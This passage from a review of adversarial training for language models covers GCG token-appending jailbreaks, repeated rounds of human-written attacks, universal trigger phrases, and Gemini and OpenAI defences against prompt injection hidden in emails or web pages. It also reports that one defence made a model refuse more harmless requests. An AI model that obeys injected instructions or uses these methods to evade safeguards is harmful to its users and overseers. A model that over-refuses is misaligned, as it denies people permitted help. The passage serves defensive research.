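On Llama 2, this training took about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, while a method that searched for real token strings took about 6,560 times as much.

The shortcut is weak because a perturbed signal may not correspond to any sentence, and a harmless-looking rewrite may move the signals well outside the budget. So even if a model resists every perturbation within the budget, that guarantees little about how it handles prompts people can type.

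For attacks that append tokens, the number of tokens can serve as a budget. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five language models against GCG. Training with 20 added tokens lowered the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. They also proved, for a much simpler model that solves linear regression problems, an error bound that depends on

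$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where the two M's are the attack lengths in testing and training. Going from 20 tokens in training to 40 would keep this ratio the same for attacks four times as long. Robustness can thus extend well beyond the training length, but all of these attacks add tokens in the same place.

### Twenty rounds of human-written examples

In earlier studies, researchers had people attack a model and then trained it on those attacks, usually for only one to three rounds. The models improved on adversarial tests, but not reliably on ordinary ones. To find out whether those studies had stopped too soon, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

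Their task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. To make 20 rounds affordable, they used only ten passages, from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and Michael Faraday's life. In each round, paid workers wrote 550 statements and earned a bonus for each valid one that fooled the model. Other workers checked the labels. The model then trained for up to 15 epochs on everything collected so far, and the next round began about a day later.

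Two comparison groups wrote the same number of statements, one without a model and the other trying to fool a model that never changed. The second group's work amounts to a single very long round, so it helps separate the effect of updating the model from the effect of collecting more adversarial examples.

The test consisted of 979 statements about the same passages, written by researchers who were not trying to fool a model. Training on ordinary statements gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds. By round 20 the order had reversed, and the model trained against an opponent that kept improving made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies roughly 79% for the model trained on ordinary statements. It was also more accurate than the model trained against an unchanging opponent, though the evidence for that difference was weaker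 (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.01 for the comparison with ordinary statements).

Someone who had stopped after three rounds would have concluded that adversarial data was worse. This is the most direct evidence that earlier studies could have used too few rounds. The model probably needed many adversarial statements before they helped because they were more varied and harder to learn from. They also contained fewer accidental clues to the labels. A model that saw only the statements, without the passages, predicted 75.4% of the labels correctly in the ordinary data and 69.7% in the adversarial data.

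However, rounds have no standard size. The first round of Adversarial NLI, an earlier dataset of the same kind, contains about 16,900 human-written examples, more than the 11,000 statements that each group wrote over all 20 rounds. The comparison therefore doesn't show that three rounds of that size are too few, especially since Wallace and colleagues concentrated their examples on ten passages, with about 700 checked statements for each.

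The gains were also mostly limited to those passages. On two existing tests with other texts, one of them designed to detect models that rely on shallow clues, all three final models scored about the same as the model they started from. Even on the ten passages, people reached 93.2%, almost nine points more than the best model. Accuracy had begun to level off by round 20, so more rounds of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap quickly.

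### Imitating human attackers

When human-written examples are expensive to collect, a program can learn to imitate them. Sinha and colleagues trained a text generator on the first round of Adversarial NLI, used it to write new attacks, and trained a classifier on those. They then tested the classifier on the unseen human-written attacks from rounds 2 and 3.

The table shows how accuracy depended on the number of human examples used to train the generator. In every case but the first, the classifier trained on 10,000 generated examples.

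| Human examples for the generator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generator | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| 100 | 33.0% | 27.8% | 28.9% |
| 500 | 37.1% | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| 1,024 | 42.7% | 36.5% | 36.1% |
| All 16,900 | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.1% |

Accuracy improved on both later rounds when the generator had about 1,000 human examples, but the gains did not carry over with fewer than 500. The classifier had already trained on all 16,900 human examples before it saw any generated ones, so 1,000 examples were enough for the generator, not for the whole defence. The task has three possible answers, so 36% is only a little better than guessing, which would score about a third.

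Training the classifier for more epochs on the original human examples did not produce the same improvement. In the linear model of Schmidt and colleagues, more training also could not replace new examples.

Training on new examples did not always help. Examples from a popular method that swaps individual words for similar ones lowered round 2 accuracy from 32.5% to 27.9%, even though they fooled classifiers more often than the human-written ones did. With examples from the best generator, which also used a small classifier to keep the labels correct, round 2 accuracy reached 43.4%.

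These tests used old attacks that people had written against other models. Sinha and colleagues did not ask people to attack the improved classifier, so their results show that it covers known human tactics better, but not how it would fare against someone who adapts to it.

### A hundred rounds against meaningless phrases

Some attacks use a short, often nonsensical phrase that changes a model's answer when placed in front of almost any text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 100 rounds of attack and retraining on a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In each round, a search found new three-word phrases that made the model label negative reviews as positive, and the model then trained on reviews with these phrases attached.

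Accuracy under attack rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, and accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly, from 82.5% to 83.9%. Shorter runs of 20 rounds reached only 11–23% under attack, depending on the settings. The 48.8% came from training only on altered reviews. When the training data also included the original reviews, accuracy under attack was 32.9% after 100 rounds. The most similar 20-round setting gave 23.1%, so the extra rounds probably helped, but less than the gap between 48.8% and 11–23% suggests.

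This is a small study on one dataset, with about 8,500 training sentences, and its final results come from one set of random seeds. Accuracy also fluctuated a lot between rounds. The attacked test reviews were all negative, so a model could improve just by answering "negative" more often. At 48.8% accuracy, the model still got more than half of them wrong.

The study also provides little evidence about nonsense inputs in the strict sense. A real review with a meaningless phrase added still has a correct label to train on, but the noise images that fooled image networks had no correct label. Text made entirely of random tokens would be closer to those images, and the experiments did not include any.

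In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on real text with random tokens added at the end, for up to 250 rounds with the smallest model, then attacked them with GCG. The attack's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and larger models benefited less. As with random noise on MNIST, training on random changes gave little protection against changes found by search.

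### More rounds and larger models

The main experiments of Howe and colleagues used GCG in training as well. They studied language models that classify text, for example as spam or not, with sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. Each round went as follows:

1. Attack some training texts by adding ten tokens at the end, and put 200 new attacked texts into a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 texts from the pool and the clean data, favouring attacked texts that are recent or cause a high loss.
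3. Train on these texts, save the model and start the next round with a longer attack.

On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on clean text stayed the same or improved. The models also became more robust to an attack with 128 steps, twice as many as the longest attack used in training.

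The number of attack steps also rose from 8 to 64 during training, so the improvement did not come from the number of rounds alone. Howe and colleagues lengthened the attack because a fixed-length attack soon stopped finding failures. If they had kept it short, the model would have learned little from the later rounds, and the attack's low success rate could have looked like convergence.

The number of rounds also varied with model size to keep total computation similar. The largest model trained for 5 rounds, with 1,000 attacked texts in total, and the smallest for 60 rounds, with 12,000. Larger models needed more computation but fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, so five rounds can be plenty for a large model but few for a small one.

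Attackers still had the advantage at any fixed model size. When the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than double its previous computation. For example, if each doubling by the defender increased the computation needed for an attack by 40%, ten doublings would multiply the defender's computation by 1,024 but the attacker's by only about 29. Larger models took more computation to attack, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if this trend continues. The trend would have to hold well beyond the model sizes they tested.

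### Attacks of a different kind

In the same study, extra rounds helped against some new attacks. Training on GCG also protected the models against BEAST, a weaker search that builds its added text one token at a time, and more training kept increasing this protection. When the attacker put the tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted. This result comes from only one random seed because the test took a lot of compute, but it suggests that the robustness the models learned depended partly on the attack's position.

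Chatbots show a similar gap. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested several defences on Llama 3 with 100 harmful requests. One attack starts with a harmful reply and uses a text generator that can fill in missing passages to propose natural-sounding prompts that might have come before it. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, so lower numbers are better.

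| Defence | GCG | Rewriting by another model | Prompts from the text generator | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbed input signals | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| Perturbed deeper signals | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% |
| *MixAT*, perturbed signals and searched text | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% |
| Perturbed signals and generated prompts | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% |

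Training on perturbed signals nearly stopped GCG but barely affected the generated prompts. Hu and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training data. The inner search finds bad perturbations near each training prompt, but even with more attack steps it can't make up for missing prompts, such as the same request in another language or in the past tense.

The paper's own method, in the last row, applies the usual perturbations to prompts from the text generator. In a separate experiment, raising the number of different prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16 lowered the generator's success rate from 54% to 22%. But 16 prompts that rarely worked as attacks gave less protection than a single effective one.

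The same kind of generator produced both the training prompts and the test prompts, so the improvement is not evidence of robustness to an unseen attack. GCG, an attack that the method did not use in training, succeeded slightly more often against this model than against the model trained on perturbed input signals alone. The defence also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On a test of requests that only sound dangerous, it answered 46% instead of 66%. The model trained on perturbed input signals alone also answered 46%.

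### Defences at AI companies

AI companies use adversarial training against prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that adversarial training made Google's Gemini models harder to attack without noticeably harming their other abilities. They also found that many defences did well on a fixed set of attacks but failed against slightly adapted ones. Since nobody can list every possible attack, they do not consider the model truly robust and recommend further safeguards outside it.

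OpenAI has gone furthest in repeating the cycle. *GPT-Red* describes increasingly strong attacking models that the company has used to train every main release since GPT-5.3. An early version found a new class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol also fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections in test scenarios kept out of training.

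These results are much better than those of the Go experiments, but they do not isolate the effect of more rounds, because the attackers also used more computation each time and the models changed between releases. The 0.05% figure also comes from an attacker whose prompts GPT-5.6 had trained on, rather than one newly trained against the finished model. OpenAI reports that, as it scaled up this training, it kept finding new attacks that could break existing models, though further training made those attacks less successful too.
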